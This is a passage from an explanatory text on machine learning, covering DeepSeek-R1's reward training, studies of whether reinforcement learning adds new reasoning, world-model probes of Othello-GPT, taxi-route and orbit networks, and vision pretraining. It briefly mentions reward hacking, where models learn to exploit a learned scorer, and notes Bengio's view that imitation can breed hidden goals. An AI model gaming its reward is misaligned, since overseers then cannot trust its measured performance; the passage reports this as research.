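In LeCun's cake analogy, reward is the cherry, because it supplies only a few bits for some samples. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much training by reward could add. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took a network of 671 billion weights that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and trained it further by reward alone, without any worked solutions. The company called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

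For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for the right format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer i with the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format is always right, each correct answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the words of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

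On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches.

The model wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million answers in total. Judging an answer's correctness gives at most one bit of information, and judging its format gives at most one more, so the rewards contained no more than 10.7 million bits, or less than 1.4 megabytes. Apart from the questions, the model received no other new information, yet its score rose fivefold. Such a large gain from so little information suggests that the number of bits does not determine how much a network can gain from training.

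The most likely explanation is that the rewards mainly drew on abilities the model already had from pretraining. Guo and colleagues credit the "substantial potential" of the pretrained network. They report that its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore been trained on plenty of reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

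Training on checkable answers also left weaknesses. R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3% after further stages that included human-style examples and rewards for being helpful. No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek used another network to score such answers. Models can learn to exploit such a scorer, which is called reward hacking, so DeepSeek limited this part of the training to a few hundred steps.

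### One attempt or a thousand

If reward training only brings out existing abilities, the base model (the network before reward training) should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

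On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts, while the reward-trained model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the expected scores are 5% for the base model and 45% for the reward-trained model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the reward-trained model still solves only the first.

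Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures, on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

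A base model might guess the right number, so the researchers read its solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school problems, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 that it usually got wrong, and at least one of its solutions was valid for 24 of them. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program must pass every test. The researchers' claim that the base model could already produce the reward-trained model's reasoning has weaker support. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigns to the reward-trained model's solutions, which they measured on only two problems.

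They also studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict text written by a stronger one. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. In this comparison, learning to predict text expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while reward training did not. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which got much of its skill from reward training.

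Pass@k also doesn't account for whether a user can tell which attempt is right. A model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little help to someone who can't. Raising the success rate of a single attempt is a real gain in ability, even if the base model could in principle have found every solution.

### What the rewards build on

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known reply to these findings. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises it as showing that longer reward training can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails even with very many attempts. Other results have been less favourable. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected school-level competition problems that popular open models usually fail in 1,024 attempts,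 including 41 that none of their 11 base models solved. The model trained with ProRL did poorly on the collection, even with 1,024 attempts. NVIDIA later reported in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that after thousands of steps ProRL's gains shrank and the model sometimes got worse.

Nobody can say exactly what a commercial model's pretraining contained, so several groups have trained small networks on artificial problems, where they control every example. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a network of 100 million weights on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of the same length, reward training raised the share solved on a single attempt but never the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they gave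 rewards for problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the network could solve only occasionally, the share solved within 128 attempts rose for those problems and for problems with up to 20 operations. If the mathematics and code that Yue and colleagues tested were already well covered in pretraining, this would explain why they saw no expansion in the problems a model could solve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also put the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. When 0.1% or less of the pretraining examples used the new setting, the network did not learn to solve harder problems there, even when it was rewarded for solving them. When 1% of the examples used it, all of them very simple problems, the network learned with the same rewards to solve harder problems, including the longest in the test.

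Abdulsalam and colleagues studied how reward training can help a network solve problems it couldn't solve after pretraining. They first trained a network to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time by the rules of an invented grammar, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a given letter. The harder problems required more steps than fit in the 256 tokens it could write. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 such problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reward training, it could solve even the hardest kinds within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a".

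None of the network's training examples contained merged steps, but its ability to learn them depended on pretraining. When the pretraining examples contained just as many reducing steps but fewer in a row, the network developed far fewer shortcuts. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After reward training, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 16 attempts at each. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. In both experiments, though, the problems were hard mainly because of a limit on how much the model could write. Without that limit, the model might have solved many of them before reward training.

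Whether such a result counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training creates new lines of reasoning by improving steps that the base model can already perform. Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the solution about twice in 100,000 attempts, so it has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the solution about once in five attempts and has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Training has then made the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new kind of step.

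Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a reward-trained model's text has to differ from its base model's. On 120 AIME problems, reward training raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the reward-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain.

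These results suggest that the base model already had most of what it needed to solve the problems. But 4% of an average solution is about 250 tokens, and the reward-trained model chose each one based on all the preceding text, so the title's phrase "a few decisions" seems an understatement. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the reward-trained model alone, so keeping the base model's variety helped.

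Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, concludes that whether reward training teaches a model anything new depends on the base model. Qu proposes measuring two things before reward training begins: how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and how reliably it carries out each step separately. A model that does well on both will mostly become more consistent. One that knows the steps but seldom completes a solution may learn to combine them, and one that lacks some of the steps needs other training first. In tests on three small models, rewards could not improve a model that knew every step but never produced a complete solution in its attempts, as the GRPO formula implies. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps solved this problem.

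Together, these experiments make a good case that reward training depends on what a network has learned beforehand. They are weaker evidence for the value of learning the structure of the world in general, because the small networks learned to predict the same kind of worked steps that they would later need.

### What people say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, rejects the idea that predicting text teaches a machine about the world. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. They imitate people, who have a model of the world, and in his view this does not give the imitator one. An agent that acts has expectations, sees the result and corrects itself. A language model in conversation, he said, does not learn from an unexpected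 reply. (Bengio has a different complaint about imitation, that it can breed hidden goals.)

People often write about what happened, so predicting text can involve predicting events. A model that fills in "water" after a description of ice left in the sun has predicted both the event and the report of it. The two predictions coincide where reports are accurate and plentiful, but differ where people are wrong. For example, many people will say that a heavy solid ball rolls down a ramp faster than a light one of the same shape, although the two accelerate equally if air resistance is negligible. A perfect model of what people write would often make the same mistake, and the cross-entropy loss would reward it for doing so. A large model may also have learned the physics from textbooks, but the loss doesn't favor the textbook answer when the model is completing a casual conversation.

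Patel replied that imitation gives a model a starting point for learning by reward. R1-Zero supports this. A program that checks a calculation provides the ground truth that Sutton finds missing from text, and the model changes in response. But this ground truth is narrow, because it covers only whether the answer was right. The model need not learn to predict how its actions would affect anything outside the conversation.

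### Why neither stage can take the credit

By late 2026, AI models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers checked step by step. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These successes don't show that prediction was responsible. After pretraining, leading models are also trained on selected examples and with rewards, and they can then use tools and make many attempts. To separate the contributions, a laboratory would have to retrain such a model without one of the training stages, using the same total computation.

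Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned chess and Go from scratch, using only rewards from games against itself. In a game like Go, one side wins even if both play at random, so the network can learn from the first game. But a network with random weights that tried to write proofs would produce strings of unrelated tokens and practically never earn a reward. Pretraining makes correct solutions likely enough that the network sometimes produces one, and training with rewards then makes it produce them reliably. Because each stage multiplies the effect of the other, we can't meaningfully assign a percentage of the result to prediction.

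The share of computing used for reward training has also grown. By DeepSeek's own figures, reward training for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), roughly 4% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with rewards "at pretraining scale", meaning with about as much computing as pretraining. Most companies do not publish the split for their current models. LeCun's cake analogy was about information rather than computation, and by that measure reward training, the cherry, is still small.

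## Do sequence predictors contain a world model? Othello, taxi routes and orbits

Nobody can write down the true state of the world behind the text on the internet, so researchers can't easily check whether a language model has learned it. Some instead study small worlds that they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They train a network only to predict sequences from one of these worlds, then compare what it has learned with the world itself.

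### A board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, in order. A disc may change colour several times after it lands, so a person would replay the game on a board to work out which moves are legal next.

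In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move, and it was given no information about the rules or the shape of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

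They then trained probes to tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was still wrong 20.4% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, but 26.2% of the time on an untrained network. The probe could not have worked out the board by itself, so the network must have learned to represent the board during training.

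The linear probes failed because they classified each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right 99.6% of the time, against about 75% for black and white. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then c = m · t. A network that stores m and t contains the colour only as their product, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong description of the state.

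### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. No training game could have contained those boards, so the later layers must to a large extent compute the legal moves from the internal board.

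Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal numbers, which left 0.10 errors. But they also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board does not explain everything. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with shortcuts.

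The very low error rate also leaves out some of the network's uncertainty, because it counts only the top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They could also use the network's internal numbers to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule an illegal move broke, but they left open whether the network uses this information.

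Several kinds of language model seem to learn the Othello board, not just one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test, and that the models' board features were very similar.

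### Valid directions on an impossible map

A network can predict legal moves without any record of the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would give a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

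They therefore tested whole continuations instead of single moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both, and the *compression* score measures how often a network meets this requirement. If the sequences lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. *Distinction recall* is the share of such continuations for which the network makes the same distinction.

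Their main example was Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks. Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. For the last column of the table, they replaced one in ten of the network's moves, on average, with a random legal one and checked whether the network still completed a valid route or game.

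| Training data | Top prediction legal | State read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
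| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when only 1% of the turns were detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network often failed to recover from a wrong turn, which a driver with a map can easily do.

To see what map a network's directions implied, Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 routes between random places. A program then rebuilt the street map from these routes, adding a false street only where a direction matched no real one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the rebuilt map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. About a fifth of this network's routes contained an error. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes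 at the same rate, the rebuilt map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the network's false streets.

The compression test is strict, however. It counts a continuation as possible if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1%, and a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another would be enough to fail. The network trained on random walks had an incoherent map, scoring only 0.50, but it still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were random.

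Networks trained on random behaviour did much better than those trained on purposeful behaviour, as LeJEPA did with the simulated robot arm. Expert games and shortest routes cover few of the possible situations, and they rarely include legal but foolish moves, so a network has little to help it tell those moves from illegal ones. The amount of data may also explain part of the difference, since there were about 180 times as many random Othello games as championship games, and the random walks contained about 40 times as much text as the shortest routes.

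### A probe made of small tasks

An astronomer who knows Newton's laws can use them for problems other than predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues asked whether the same is true of a network that predicts orbits well. Their method of fine-tuning copies of the network on small artificial data sets, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, has five steps:

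1. Choose the world model to test, as a rule φ that gives the true state φ(x) of each input x.
2. Make many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. If the states are separate, like Othello boards, toss a coin for each state and give all its inputs the same result, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on each data set.
4. Let every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
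5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs, across all the copies.

If m(x) is the prediction of a fine-tuned copy, the two scores, before rescaling, are

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D is high if inputs with different states often get different ones. Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R and a D of zero. Since the outputs are set by coin flips, no prediction for an unseen state is right or wrong. The probe measures only whether the network groups inputs by state.

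For the orbits, the researchers trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions of planets in new systems. The true state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the outputs in the 100 small data sets were weighted sums of them. The researchers compared the network with a simple model that received the true state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

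### Five galaxies, five laws

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points badly.

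In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, they looked for the law behind the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. For a simple model that received the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

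They also gave a smaller test to three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet along its orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law certainly appears many times in these models' training data, so the test shows that they did not recognise where it applied, rather than that they lacked it. The test covered only five solar systems, and the companies have since released much stronger models.

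The taxi study includes a similar result for an older model, GPT-4. It solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its score on this test, called compression, was only 0.21.

### Kepler's ellipses may be enough

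*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* compares the network to Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their shape before Newton explained them by a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) take the comparison literally in their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*. They first blame the way the original network received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, since a linear probe on the codes for the bins explained 86% of the variance in the coordinates.

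Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates and added some noise in training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well.

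The physics explains why two positions can be enough. If the sun is at the origin and its pull has strength 1, a planet at r(t) moves approximately according to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The last term is the effect of the force. A network that receives only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long arc, so it has to compute this term or something equivalent.

This is good evidence that a network's design influences what it learns, but weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. Rearranging the formula gives the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so any network that predicts the next position well almost has to contain the force in a form that a linear probe can read. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same pull. In the original experiment the masses varied, and they could not be worked out from two positions.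 Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of fine-tuning on new tasks.

The networks with a long memory also predicted better, so training for prediction alone does not favor the force. The ellipse and the force give the same orbit for an undisturbed planet. Their predictions would differ for a rocket that fired its engine halfway round, but the training data contained no such interventions.

### What the inductive bias probe leaves open

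A network may need only part of the state, and Vafa and colleagues found signs of this. When they fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board, the board was often wrong, but the errors frequently didn't change which moves were legal. In the inductive bias probe, networks were also more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal moves than two boards with different ones. The networks had been trained only to predict legal moves, and a partial board was enough for that, though it might not be enough for counting the discs.

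The results also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. In the Othello version of the probe, scores were rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A pretrained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.86 for R and 0.36 for D with 10 examples per data set, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. A low score may therefore mean that brief fine-tuning did not use what the network had learned. For the orbits, the researchers also tried an easier version in which the network had already received some of the outputs for each test orbit, but the result was still poor.

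At the standard setting of 100 examples, the pretrained transformer did no better than one that started from random weights. It scored 0.70 against 0.71 for R, and 0.62 against 0.84 for D. But on more natural tasks, pretraining raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% in judging which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% in judging whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half. The study therefore supports the transfer claim, even though it is the strongest evidence against the world-model claim. Pretraining probably helped on these tasks because they depend on individual squares, whereas labels assigned to each board by coin toss are unrelated to what is on it.

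Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who study a network's internals rather than its behaviour, accept a world model that explains only part of what the network does. They call a world model *local* if it works only for some kinds of input, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. Othello-GPT has a world model by their standard, even though it also uses shortcuts, but a similar network does not have one by the standard of the inductive bias probe.

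### Decodable, used and general

Structure is *decodable* if a simple probe can read it from a network's internal numbers, whether or not the network uses it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games. The best chose legal moves up to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but a suitable opponent could get any of the 24 to play illegal moves. The probe often decoded a board on which the network's move was illegal. They concluded that the decoded board played no causal role in the choice of move in most of the networks.

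A model's internal structure is *causally used* if changing it changes the output as the same change in the real world would. Othello-GPT passes this test for most positions, but its success may depend on the rules of Othello. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on simpler versions of the game. The board could still be decoded from the network in every version, but edits worked less well with each simplification. In one version, discs never change colour and every game fills the board with the same chequered pattern, so the network can predict legal moves from which squares are full, without tracking colours.

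A failed edit also doesn't prove that the network can't use the structure. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network on a simple moving scene, in which two discs drift across a flat space while a row of 128 light sensors records them. A probe could read where the discs were, but changing the network's internal numbers along the probe's directions did not move a disc properly in the next predicted frame. The disc did move when the researchers trained a separate map from disc positions to internal numbers and overwrote the network's numbers with the map's output. Their explanation is that the network never reduced the scene to a list of positions. It seems instead to have shifted its recent frames along and gradually turned them into the next one.

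Structure *generalises* if it still works outside the training data, but it can generalise in one respect and not another. Othello-GPT's board still worked on positions that no game can reach, and the random-walk network could handle detours. Neither result shows that the structure will be useful for a new task. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested language models on block-stacking puzzles with up to five more blocks than in their training. Linear probes could still identify valid actions, but the models trained on random moves never reached a goal. Planning requires more than identifying valid actions, and random moves contain little information about how to reach a particular goal.

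## Learning to see by generating images and video

After years of work on predicting video, LeCun came to think predicting pixels was the wrong approach. For a long time most of the evidence supported him. Networks that learned to produce images also learned something about the objects in them, but networks trained in other ways learned more, or learned it more efficiently. In 2026 researchers at Google turned an image generator and a video generator into vision systems that rival the best specialist ones.

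### Pixels in place of words

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained a network on photographs the way language models are trained on text. The network, about the size of GPT-2, learned to predict each pixel of a small image from the pixels before it. It received the pixels as one long sequence, and its design did not encode the fact that images have rows. In a picture 32 pixels wide, it had to learn from the data that a pixel usually resembles the one directly above it, 32 places earlier in the sequence.

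The team, which included Sutskever, then froze the network and fitted a linear probe to name the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. The probe was 96.3% accurate, beating a strong convolutional network trained on the labels. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy to 99.0%, matching the best networks pretrained on labels. This was much stronger support for the transfer claim than the 2014 result, in which pretraining made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 when every image had a label.

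The closest competitor was SimCLR, a contrastive method. Such a method makes two altered versions of a photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains an encoder to give both similar representations while keeping different photographs apart. OpenAI's *Image GPT* lists SimCLR's probe at 95.3%. But training the largest network to predict pixels one by one took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, compared with about 70 for a contrastive network of similar accuracy.

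The computation required also rises steeply with the size of the image, because a transformer compares each position in its sequence with the earlier ones. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 increases the number of positions from 1,024 to 50,176, a factor of 49, and the number of comparisons by a factor of about 2,400. To compete on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues had to replace the pixels with a shorter code from another network, and their probe then reached 69.0% accuracy.

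### Hiding most of the picture

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, found a way to learn from pixels with less computation. A masked autoencoder cuts a photograph into squares, hides about three quarters of them at random, and learns to fill them in. The encoder processes only the visible squares, which saves most of the computation.

How well a masked autoencoder performs depends on the test. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) reports that a linear probe on a medium-sized masked autoencoder named 63.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while fine-tuning the same kind of network gave 83.3%. According to *Stare at What You See* (2022), the probe reached 68.0% with twice as much pretraining, but MoCo v3 and DINO, which compare representations, reached 76.7% and 78.2% with much less pretraining.

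He and colleagues replied that the two scores are "largely uncorrelated". The 2023 paper supports this. Its method chooses which squares to hide instead of picking them at random, and one version raised the probe's accuracy by 3 points but the fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.06. A masked autoencoder apparently learns a good deal about objects, but stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Fine-tuning can reorganise this information, but requires more labels. With 30% of ImageNet's labels, the fine-tuned network scored 79.0%.

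Pretraining also made the fine-tuned networks more robust. On a set of photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, He and colleagues' largest masked autoencoder scored 68.2%, while a network of the same size trained only on labels scored 33.1%.

### Ninety per cent of the variance

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tried to explain why a network can rebuild images well but recognise their contents poorly. Their explanation, which generalises the problem of the curtain and the ball, is that in ordinary photographs the features that reduce squared error the most help the least with recognition.

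Principal component analysis represents each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in pixel values they explain. For photographs, the early patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the late ones are fine edges and textures. Balestriero and LeCun removed some of these patterns from every picture in Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 kinds of object, and trained a classifier on what remained.

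The classifier was right 45% of the time with the patterns that explain 90% of the variance, and 55% of the time with only the weakest patterns, which together explain 20%. The first set reconstructs the pictures far better, losing 10% of the variance instead of 80%. Still, "uninformative" is too strong a word for features that give 45% accuracy, when guessing would give 0.5%.

The conflict between reconstruction and classification also depends on the images. For images without a background, the features that were best for reconstruction were also good for classification, even in a small representation. The conflict grew with busier backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution. This may be one reason layer-by-layer pretraining looked so good on handwritten digits.

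Networks also learn the useful patterns last. In a simple linear network with a step size of 0.001, each step multiplies the error in a pattern of variance λ by 1 − 0.001λ. The error halves in about 7 steps when λ is 100, but takes about 690 when λ is 1. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order in deep autoencoders, and suggest that this is why masked autoencoders keep improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after their reconstructions look good.

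In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs of ten kinds of object. The two networks in each pair were identical, except that one was also trained on the labels. Both rebuilt the images equally well, but at a given reconstruction error, accuracy in naming the objects ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error therefore can't show which network has learned to recognise the objects, just as the likelihood could not show whether a VAE's latents were empty.

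Balestriero and LeCun then asked whether it helps to damage the input and have the network restore it. For linear networks they proved that adding Gaussian noise has no effect on what the representation can be used for. If a pattern has variance λ and the noise has variance σ², storing that pattern reduces the squared error by

λ² / (λ + σ²),

which increases with λ whatever the noise. A network with room for only a few patterns will therefore keep the same ones as before. Masking can change the choice, because the network has to work out the hidden parts from the visible ones. In their calculations it helped on photographs of 100 kinds of object, but most forms of it did harm on handwritten digits, and the best size of mask varied. An engineer who doesn't yet know the task has no good way to choose.

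They also pointed out that the conflict disappears if the representation is large enough to hold both kinds of pattern. Bengio and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for the missing ping-pong ball in their textbook, and the generators of 2026 are large enough to test it.

### Answers in colour

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, to answer questions about a photograph by generating a new image. To find the skateboards, a user asks for a version of the photograph in which skateboards are pure yellow, and a simple program then collects the pixels closest to yellow. To show which way each surface faces, the model uses the three components of the direction as the amounts of red, green and blue.

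Distances need a more careful code, since they have no upper limit and colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first convert a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1,

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²,

and then turn this number into a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the colour cube. The first metre takes up 17% of the scale, while the metre between 10 and 11 takes up only 2%, so nearby distances are the most precise. Because both steps are reversible, a program can turn the painted colours back into metres. For a phone photograph of a temple in Kyoto, the network put one point at 13.7 metres; measuring on Google Maps gave 12.9.

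They taught the generator these codes by continuing its original training with examples of the vision tasks mixed in at what they call a very low ratio. Other Google models labelled the photographs among these examples, and graphics software supplied the distances and surface directions. None of the examples came from the data sets used for testing. They named the resulting model Vision Banana.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best specialist not trained on this data set | Best specialist trained on it |
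|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel in street scenes (overlap) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| Find an object from a description (overlap) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 |
| Separate individual objects (combined score) | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 |
| Distance (share of pixels within 25%) | 92.9% | 91.8% (Depth Anything 3) | |
| Surface direction (mean error) | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2, though it had trained on one of the four data sets) | |

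Overlap is the area the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. On these measures, one network matched or beat several systems built for single tasks, and people who compared its ordinary pictures with those of Nano Banana Pro liked them about equally. The results for distance varied more than the average suggests. On driving scenes from nuScenes, its estimates were within 25% of the true distance for 64% of pixels, compared with 84% for the specialist UniK3D.

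Generating the answer as an image also helps when a photograph is ambiguous. A generative model learns the distribution of possible answers and can sample one, whereas specialist models need custom loss functions to avoid averaging them.

### Depth from a video generator

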